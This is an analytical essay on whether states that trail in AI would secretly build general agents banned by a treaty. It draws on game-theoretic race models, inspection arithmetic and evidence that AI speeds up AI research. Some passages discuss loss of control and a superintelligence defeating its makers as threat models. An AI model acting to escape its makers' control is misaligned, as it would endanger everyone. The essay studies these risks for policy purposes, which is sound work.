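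India also voted against it. India wanted to keep the subject in an older forum in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any member can therefore block a treaty. On civilian AI, its government has asked for a share of the technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems and access to AI for all, especially in poorer countries.

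France has worried about restricting its own AI development while competitors continue theirs. In December 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". An international treaty would address part of this concern because it would bind competitors too. But it would not give France an AI industry the size of America's, and at the Paris summit Macron announced €109 billion of private investment to help build one.

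### Would the same objections apply to a tool-only treaty?

Xiang's objection would apply in full to a treaty that allowed only narrow AI tools if it left American chip controls in place. Gao's objection would apply only in part, because narrow tools would stay legal and he already accepts that some systems need restricting.

Unsurprisingly, none of these officials and advisers threatened to build a forbidden system in secret. A government that planned to cheat on a treaty would have little reason to criticize it publicly, and might prefer to sign it without complaint. Public complaints are therefore better evidence about whether a state would join, and on what terms, than about whether it would comply afterwards.

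Lagging states may also exaggerate what they would need in return for agreeing. Sounding hard to satisfy helps a state that expects to negotiate, and China's commerce ministry has mixed threats with offers of dialogue, as one would expect from a government that wants better terms. Leicht and Singer think China's rejection probably reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and that it may soften as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

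Offering China a slowdown that included relief from the chip controls would show whether its refusal is a bargaining position or settled. If Beijing still refused, the controls were not the main obstacle. Washington instead tightened the controls in 2026.

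## When would a lagging state gain by building banned agents?

A lagging state would gain by secretly building a general agent if it gets little out of the treaty and has a fair chance of hiding the project, unless it believes that the harm from losing control of the agent would be several times greater than the benefit of success. That belief matters at least as much as how far behind the state is. Some writers conclude that a well-informed government would never cheat, and others that the temptation to cheat would break any treaty.

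### One project instead of many

A general agent would attract a lagging state because it might do the work of many separate tool programmes. A state that is behind in ten fields could try to catch up in each, but every programme needs its own data and specialists, and any programme can fail. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, the state would catch up in all ten less than 3% of the time. An agent that could write software, plan experiments and design weapons would help in all ten fields at once, and it might also help to build its own successor.

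A state that expects to stay second also has less to lose than the leader, whose position is much more comfortable. If inspectors catch the lagging state, it forfeits the benefits of the treaty, but it already considered those benefits small.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this kind of temptation would make any arms control on superintelligence unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, quotes his argument that being "months behind on AGI [artificial general intelligence] could mean being permanently left behind". The post also quotes Hunter Ash, an avowed opponent of the AI safety movement, on why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. Ash argues that fear of retaliation would not restrain a secret builder, because a country that discovered a rival's finished superintelligence could not start building its own in reply,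 whereas a country under nuclear attack can fire back.

A lagging state has less reason to build banned agents if narrow tools are good enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. If so, a patient lagging state could get most of the wealth from systems the treaty allows, without the risk of building agents, and its remaining reason to cheat would be military.

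### Would a state that understood the danger build?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a lagging state would not gain by building banned agents. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody is close to making a superintelligence follow its operators' intentions, so it would kill its makers along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat and strong reasons to help enforce the ban.

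Their conclusion follows if they are right about the danger and rulers agree with them. They concede that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many people who worry about AI think the odds are closer to these than to certain death.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. But the example also shows that a state may build a forbidden weapon, and in their view, building superintelligence is itself the fatal step.

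A tool-only treaty would also ban agents much weaker than the ones states fear. A lagging state might plan to build an agent about as capable as a good engineer, run a hundred thousand copies of it until it had caught up, and stop there. Its scientists could sincerely believe this was safe. But it is doubtful that the state would stop, because it could also use those agents to develop better ones.

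For rulers who remain unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares propose monitoring and threats. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all warning that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Few small states would defy that coalition. But China, the state most likely to lag, is one of its members. If China defected, the remaining coalition would be weaker and would be threatening a nuclear power.

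### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Whether restraint can last depends on what each state would do if it were sure the other was complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would cheat, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to comply if the other does, and cheats only because it fears the other will.

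Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a rational state would rather not build it, provided that nobody else does. They start from the assumption behind the usual argument for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

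In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

These payoffs are the same for both states, but a laggard's might differ from the leader's. Suppose the laggard values mutual restraint at only 3 because it expects to stay behind. Complying is then its better choice only if the leader is more likely than not to comply. If it values mutual restraint at 1.5, it does better by racing even if the leader is certain to comply. Lock-in could put the laggard in a prisoner's dilemma while the leader is still in a trust dilemma.

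*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a formula for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when mutual restraint can be stable. Two countries each choose a normal or a hurried pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either hurries, both lose c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The expected gain from hurrying alone, before subtracting c, is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, either mutual restraint or mutual racing is stable once both countries have settled on it.

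Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. Restraint becomes easier to sustain if the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime, especially if AGI is still far off. Useful narrow tools provide such benefits, which gives a tool-only treaty an advantage over a complete halt, as long as the laggard gets a decent share of the tools.

The LessWrong post calculates how low the probability of catastrophe must be for a state to gain, on average, by building alone. If winning has value W, catastrophe has value −D, and the outcome when nobody builds has value zero, the probability must be below W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. But the post assumes that a state loses nothing by refraining. If a laggard values life under the treaty at −W/2, the 10% threshold rises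 to 15%.

### What would happen without the treaty?

A lagging state that resents the treaty should also consider that, without one, the leader would probably win the resulting race and pull further ahead. The leader's accidents could harm the lagging state too.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state's choice depends on the risk it faces if it holds back. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A state concerned only with its own survival would therefore build, despite the danger to humanity. If a ban with inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same state should hold back.

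This reasoning gives a laggard a good reason to sign but a weaker reason to comply afterwards, because it might do best by violating the treaty while the leader obeys it. The balance of power may also shift after signing, so a state that was content at first might not stay content.

### Early race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success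 is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. If the second team lets the leader win, the second team has a 60% chance of getting 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.3. To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, which would also make its expected payoff just below 0.3, so it has no reason to try. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.35 from losing.

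The laggard never wins in this version of the model, but the leader cuts corners on safety because the laggard might do so. At an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one in two if nobody knows anyone's capability, and two in three if everybody does. Treaty inspections could therefore add to the risk, because inspectors who check for banned projects may also reveal how close the race would be. The model is a poor guide to compliance, though, because in it every team builds and a disaster can do no worse than cancel the prize.

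*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait before deploying a technology. Each learns about the technology at random intervals, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy some version of the technology or wait until it understands it better. More powerful versions are more likely to win. They are also more likely to cause a disaster, except at the top level of knowledge, where the technology is safe. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between the states, and a shared disaster is worth −1. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

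The most dangerous laggard is behind but still has a chance. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race and can still win, but only by cutting a corner. Runners who are level have little reason to risk cheating, and those far behind give up. A state would take this kind of risk only if it strongly disliked losing and its inferior technology had a reasonable chance of working. Britain would be unlikely to do so to match a new American weapon, but Russia might.

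When both conditions hold, the danger can fall if the laggard catches up. A treaty that kept China about six months behind might therefore be dangerous, because it could leave China close enough to build an agent but too far behind to expect to catch up lawfully. States with no frontier developer would be more likely to give up.

The same model implies that safety research that makes banned agents somewhat safer could lead a lagging state to build one it had considered too dangerous. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, the laggard may stay out if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk of disaster slightly above 17%. Below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

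### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closest to the question of secret defection. They want to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Aguirre, who proposed the compute caps and Tool AI, is one of the co-authors. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. The model has five variables:

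- Δ is the leader's lead in capability, starting from 0 at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1, and both states pay it whoever causes the catastrophe.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the lead determines who wins.
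- s is safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing winner therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, and the laggard wins with probability q = 1 − P. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises to r = q/(q + P × e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps.

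The laggard's threshold comes from comparing two payoffs while the leader pauses:

- If the laggard pauses, it expects q + (1 − q)(1 − W).
- If it races, it expects r[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − r)(1 − W).

Subtracting 1 − W from both, pausing is at least as good when qW ≥ r[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]. Dividing by r and rearranging gives (1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − q/r). From the definition of r, 1 − q/r equals P(1 − e^(−B)). The laggard therefore pauses if

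C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

A similar calculation shows when the leader would pause even if the laggard raced:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Each state has one threshold for pausing when the other pauses and another for pausing when the other races. These thresholds produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so damaging that both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, either mutual pausing or mutual racing can last, as in Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

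Take W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2. The leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It pauses whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.35, but the laggard pauses only above about 3.56. Subversion occupies the range between. At C = 2, the payoffs are:

| | Leader pauses | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard pauses | Leader 0.88, laggard 0.12 | Leader 0.53, laggard −0.26 |
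| Laggard races | Leader 0.51, laggard 0.21 | Leader 0.45, laggard −0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing, whether the leader races or pauses. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it is likely to win anyway and does not want to add its own 15% risk. It therefore pauses and accepts a large chance of losing. The laggard would still prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing, so it might sign a treaty that it intends to break.

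With these values of W and σ, Subversion cannot occur unless the gap Δ is above about 0.13. At exact parity, both states race if C is below about 1.6 and are in Trust if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Cutting the prize W to 0.7 while keeping the gap at 0.2 lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.56 to about 2.2. Raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers it to about 1.6.

The model appears to contradict Stafford and colleagues' finding that hopeless laggards give up, because the threshold in Roussel and colleagues' formula keeps rising as the laggard falls further behind. At Δ = 0.5, the laggard still races at C = 2, even though racing gives it only a 3% chance of winning. It does so because racing carries no penalty unless it wins and then loses control. But its expected gain is less than 0.01, so a modest bill for chips and electricity could deter it.

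Punishment matters for the same reason. In the table, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing alone, so an expected penalty of 0.1 would make it pause, even if nobody stopped the project. That penalty would also shrink the range of C that leads to Subversion from 1.35–3.56 to about 1.35–1.8.

A pause in this model is also temporary. Someone eventually wins safely, usually the leader, so a laggard that complies expects only 0.12. Under a lasting ban on agents, nobody would win, and the laggard might value compliance more highly. If it valued compliance at 0.3 and still had a 38% chance of winning by racing, it would race only if C were below about 0.37. However, a leader that had stopped for good would be easier to overtake, which would make racing more attractive.

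In the newest of these models, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment rather than only once, while safety research advances at a constant speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

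The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing cannot last, and the leader develops until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then waits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern is possible. For two evenly matched firms with no safety gap, keeping pace with safety research is worth at least as much as racing forever once the danger passes a certain threshold. If racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the racing speed, that threshold is equivalent to a steady 10% chance of disaster a year.

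When the leader waits, the laggard keeps racing until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the risk comes only from the most advanced system. A laggard that built a banned agent, by contrast, would pass a leader that had stopped and create the danger itself. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

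### The gamble with inspectors

None of these models of a race between states gives inspectors a chance to catch the laggard and stop the project. A simple example can add one. Suppose a successful secret project is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the project in time to stop it, which costs the state 0.2 in sanctions and lost benefits. An undetected project has an 85% chance of success and a 15% chance of a catastrophe costing C. Defection is then worth

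0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.325 − 0.075C.

A state that values compliance at 0.1 should defect if C is below 3. One that values it at 0.3 should defect only if C is below about 0.33, which means it considers the loss from catastrophe much smaller than the gain from success. Tripling the value of compliance therefore cuts the threshold by a factor of nine.

The result is also sensitive to the other numbers:

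| Change to the example | Defects if compliance is worth 0.1 | Defects if compliance is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | C below 3 | C below 0.33 |
| Catastrophe risk of 5% instead of 15% | C below 11 | C below 3 |
| Detection chance of 75% instead of 50% | Never | Never |
| Detection costs 0.6 instead of 0.2 | C below 0.33 | Never |
| Half of undetected projects produce nothing | C below 0.33 | Never |

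The last row usually gets too little attention. A state that trails the leader in general models and has a fraction as many chips, some of them hidden from inspectors, may well spend years on an agent that is not much use. The original example excludes this outcome by assuming that every project that escapes the inspectors either works or ends in catastrophe.

If the laggard thinks the leader may be cheating too, it places less value on staying in the treaty. If that value falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold for C rises from 0.33 to about 1.7. Inspecting the leader therefore reduces the laggard's temptation to defect, apart from any chance of catching the laggard.

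### Do leaders judge the danger correctly?

A government acts on what it believes C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. They also cite new government AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence that any government thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as success would be good. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

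Much of the evidence also concerns Americans and the heads of American companies. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, yet both kept building. The post also says that Xi Jinping has spoken of losing control of AI, but that an outsider can hardly tell how much weight to give his remarks. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan writes that the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. They may fear each other more than they fear AGI, or they may not believe their own warnings.

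Rulers may also judge outcomes by what happens to them personally. A ruler who expects defeat by a rival to mean prison or death may see subordination as no better than extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this means W = 1 and C = 0, and the laggard then races whatever the size of the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that fast progress might let people live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which could tempt an elderly leader.

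Secrecy would make governments more likely to misjudge the risk. The people best placed to estimate it would have careers and budgets that depended on the project they were running, and outside scientists could not check their work. One capable state with an unusually optimistic estimate would be enough for a banned agent to be built, even if other governments judged the risk correctly.

The first atomic bomb, whose history Stafford and colleagues recount, is a partial precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some physicists remained worried until the Trinity test in July 1945. The programme was driven partly by fear of a German bomb, yet the test went ahead two months after Germany had surrendered.

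## Does a lead in narrow tools help a state build general agents?

A lead in narrow tools would help a state build general agents, but probably less than a lead in chips would. Permitted tools can improve chip layouts, tune the code that runs on chips and search for better algorithms. They do little to provide the factories, power stations and large experiments that building such agents also requires. Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from general coding agents, which a tool-only treaty might ban.

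A lead in narrow tools might deter a laggard from cheating if it would let the leader rebuild banned agents quickly. A laggard that built an agent in secret might then only restart a race that it would lose. But the laggard might also cheat because it fears that the leader would restart the race first.

### Chips and data centres

Engineers already use narrow AI to design chips. Google has used AlphaChip, a program that arranges blocks of circuitry, in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. Researchers disagree about how much it helped. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques generally did better. Google objected that the group had skipped a training stage the method relies on. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, found redundant logic to remove from a TPU's arithmetic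 circuits, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

A better design is useful only to a state that can manufacture it. Layout software would not relieve Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

AI can also get more work out of existing chips by improving kernels, the small programs that do a model's heavy arithmetic. In *CAKE* (2026), an AI agent started from a published kernel for Nvidia chips and cut its running time by 18–23% on average. For another kernel, the agent could time the official version but not read its code. It wrote one that ran about twice as fast as the official version. A 20% cut in running time lets a chip do 25% more of that work in a day. But a training run uses many kernels and also spends time moving data, so the whole run would gain less.

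Gains of this size are small next to the gap in chips. Even if a tool doubled the useful work of every Huawei chip and American engineers had nothing similar, Huawei's 2026 output would rise only from under 4% of Nvidia's to under 8%.

The evidence for data centres also suggests modest savings. AlphaEvolve wrote a job-scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That is a lot of machines, but better scheduling does not speed up the construction of power stations.

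Data centres built for permitted tools would help a state build general agents much more than the tools themselves would. A state could lawfully fill a building with chips to simulate drugs or forecast the weather, then use the same chips to train an agent. If the treaty did not limit such data centres, the leading state could use its advantage in computing to train agents as soon as the treaty collapsed.

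### Code and algorithms

AlphaEvolve is a good test of how far a fairly narrow tool can improve training code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to the program. The system compiles and scores the results, then keeps the best programs for another round of changes.

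In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 1% saving is worthwhile on a very expensive training run, but it would not change which state built general agents first.

The evaluator is the main limit on this method. A computer can time a kernel in seconds, but nobody knows how to write a program that determines whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

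AlphaEvolve would also be hard to classify under a treaty. It looks like a narrow tool because it only edits code to raise a score that a person has chosen, but it runs on general language models and can go through many rounds without supervision. MIRI's draft agreement might let a state own such a system but not use it on AI training, because the draft restricts research that would make general models much cheaper to train.

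Some algorithms are also hard to discover without large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks this matters little for AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale. It would matter more under a treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP, since researchers would have to guess which methods work better above the cap.

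### Data, experiments and staff

General agents learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, and narrow tools can check their answers. A proof checker can grade mathematics, and a circuit simulator can grade chip designs. This practice can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A state with the best checkers would start with a large stock of practice problems for an agent, though how much time that would save is a guess.

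Experiments depend more on chips. A narrow tool might predict which training runs are likely to fail, so researchers could skip some of those, but they would still have to run the promising ones. The leader's advantage in experiments is mostly that it can run more of them at once.

Permitted work would also keep staff in practice, since training a protein model uses many of the same methods as training a general one. When the United States refurbished a nuclear warhead in the 2000s, it had to relearn how to make a classified material called Fogbank, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it had left. A state with a busy tool industry would be less likely to forget how to train large models. Its old training code would also still run, which makes AI development easier to restart than production of a nuclear material.

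### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

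METR's estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

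Forecasters still took the result seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

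A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on the LessWrong forum, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the industry's best scores to April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance explains most of the acceleration since.

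OpenAI's data raise the same problem. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

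AI may have caused some of this jump, but the data do not show how much. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account of a backlog. The backlog probably explains more of the jump than AI assistance does. Pachocki thinks that a burst of new training algorithms, found partly by AI, could come as early as 2027.

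Loss is also an incomplete measure of how good an agent will be. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures, points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning at all. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows how much loss can miss.

None of these measurements isolates narrow tools. Anthropic's staff work with general coding agents that can write software, run experiments and fix their own mistakes. If a treaty banned those agents, the speed-up from the remaining tools might be closer to AlphaEvolve's 1% than to METR's factor of two. A treaty that kept advanced coding assistants legal, as Aguirre's proposal would, could preserve more of the speed-up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which would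 make it difficult to write a rule that allowed help with coding but not with AI research.

After a ban, the leader would keep the improved kernels, training code and chip designs that agents had already produced, and could use them again later. For the first few years of a treaty, these may be worth more than any permitted tool.

### The parts of the work that stay slow

Even very good tools save limited time if they help with only part of a project. Suppose building a general agent takes 24 months without AI tools. If the tools make 60% of the work five times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52 of the original time. If they cover 90% of the work, it takes 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28. The table compares a leader with these tools to a laggard whose tools only double the speed of the same work.

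| Share of work the tools cover | Leader, five times as fast | Laggard, twice as fast | Leader finishes earlier by | Limit with infinitely fast tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52%, or 12.5 months | 70%, or 16.8 months | 4.3 months | 40%, or 9.6 months |
| 90% | 28%, or 6.7 months | 55%, or 13.2 months | 6.5 months | 10%, or 2.4 months |

The leader's tools are two and a half times as fast as the laggard's, but if each state's tools cover 60% of the work, the laggard takes only about a third longer to finish. Once tools are good, speeding up the work they don't cover saves more time than improving them further. In this example, raising the leader's tools from five times as fast to ten times would cut its total time from 52% to 46% of what it would need without tools. Halving the time spent on everything else would cut it to 32%. If most of that remaining time is spent waiting for experiments,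 the leader would gain more from extra chips than from better tools.

The calculation assumes that each part of the work starts only after the previous one is finished. If engineers instead write the code while builders put up the data centre, and construction takes 24 months, faster coding does not bring the finish forward. A state that already had a suitable data centre would avoid the construction delay.

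The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the estimates for Anthropic. Progress at 1.7 times the old speed means a fixed amount of research takes 59% of the time it used to, which is possible only if AI helped with at least 41% of the work. General agents could plausibly help with that much, since they can write code and analyse results, but it would be surprising if a program that only tuned kernels did.

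Coding is a real case in which there may or may not be a bottleneck. According to METR's *Notes* page, Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done, though some METR colleagues disagree.

A comment on Kwa's post explains what the eightfold figure implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. Eight times as much code means either that the other work was not such a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is worth little. Another comment favours the second explanation, at least for products, because teams can test more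 ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

Chips could still become the bottleneck later. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra research labour must help at least somewhat by itself, because Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. But that result is compatible with chips limiting progress at several times today's pace. A leader with plenty of chips would reach such a limit later than a laggard with few.

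### Could the leader's head start deter cheating?

A leader that could rebuild quickly could respond to cheating without bombs or sanctions. In the example where tools cover 90% of the work, the leader could start 6.5 months after the laggard and still finish at the same time. In the 60% case, it could start 4.3 months after. A laggard that expected inspectors to find its project before then would know that cheating would probably end the treaty and leave it in second place. The real margin might be wider, since the example gives both states the same chips and a secret project would have to evade inspectors.

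The economist Thomas Schelling analysed a similar problem in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, a 1962 article in Foreign Affairs. Suppose every country had destroyed its weapons. People would still know how to make them, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. The prospect of that race could deter an attack, because the victim might rearm and fight back. The stability of disarmament would depend on how much advantage a head start gave. Governments could safely wait if a country that started late could still catch up. But if a small lead would decide the outcome, each government would want to start early, partly because it expected the others to do the same.

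Tools that shorten the leader's rebuild therefore make the treaty more stable only if the leader waits. If the leader starts first, the laggard cannot catch up, so only the leader can threaten to win a resumed race. In the 90% case, the laggard finishes 6.5 months behind even if it discovers the leader's project and responds on the first day.

### Why the same ability would alarm the laggard

A laggard has to consider what the leader could do as well as what it is doing. If the laggard thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the leader will secretly begin a breakout, it should put the chance of one within ten years at about 65%. Starting its own project first might then look like insurance, but the leader would see it as the cheating it had feared.

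Preparing to respond to cheating also looks much like preparing to cheat. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes how European armies in 1914 relied on railways and reserves, and how hard it was to stop mobilisation once it had begun. The steps that prepared a country for war were the same ones that would start it. An extract in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) describes the worst confrontation as one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. If the leading state kept spare data centres and practised teams in case China cheated, Chinese planners would be in a similar position.

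Late in life, Schelling still thought that abolishing nuclear weapons could be dangerous for this reason. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he expected the former nuclear powers to keep plans to rebuild their weapons and attack each other's facilities. First Things' *No-Nukes Makes a Nervous World* quotes his prediction that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

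In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that Schelling overrated what a country could do with a handful of weapons that nobody else had. The same disagreement applies to agents. The first state with a general agent as capable as a good engineer could not immediately dictate terms to a nuclear power, because factories would still have to build the weapons the agent designed, giving rivals time to catch up. But if agents could rapidly build better agents, a lead of a few months might become decisive. Davidson thinks the evidence on that "could still go either way". Until it is clearer, a cautious lagging state would have reason to plan for the worse case.

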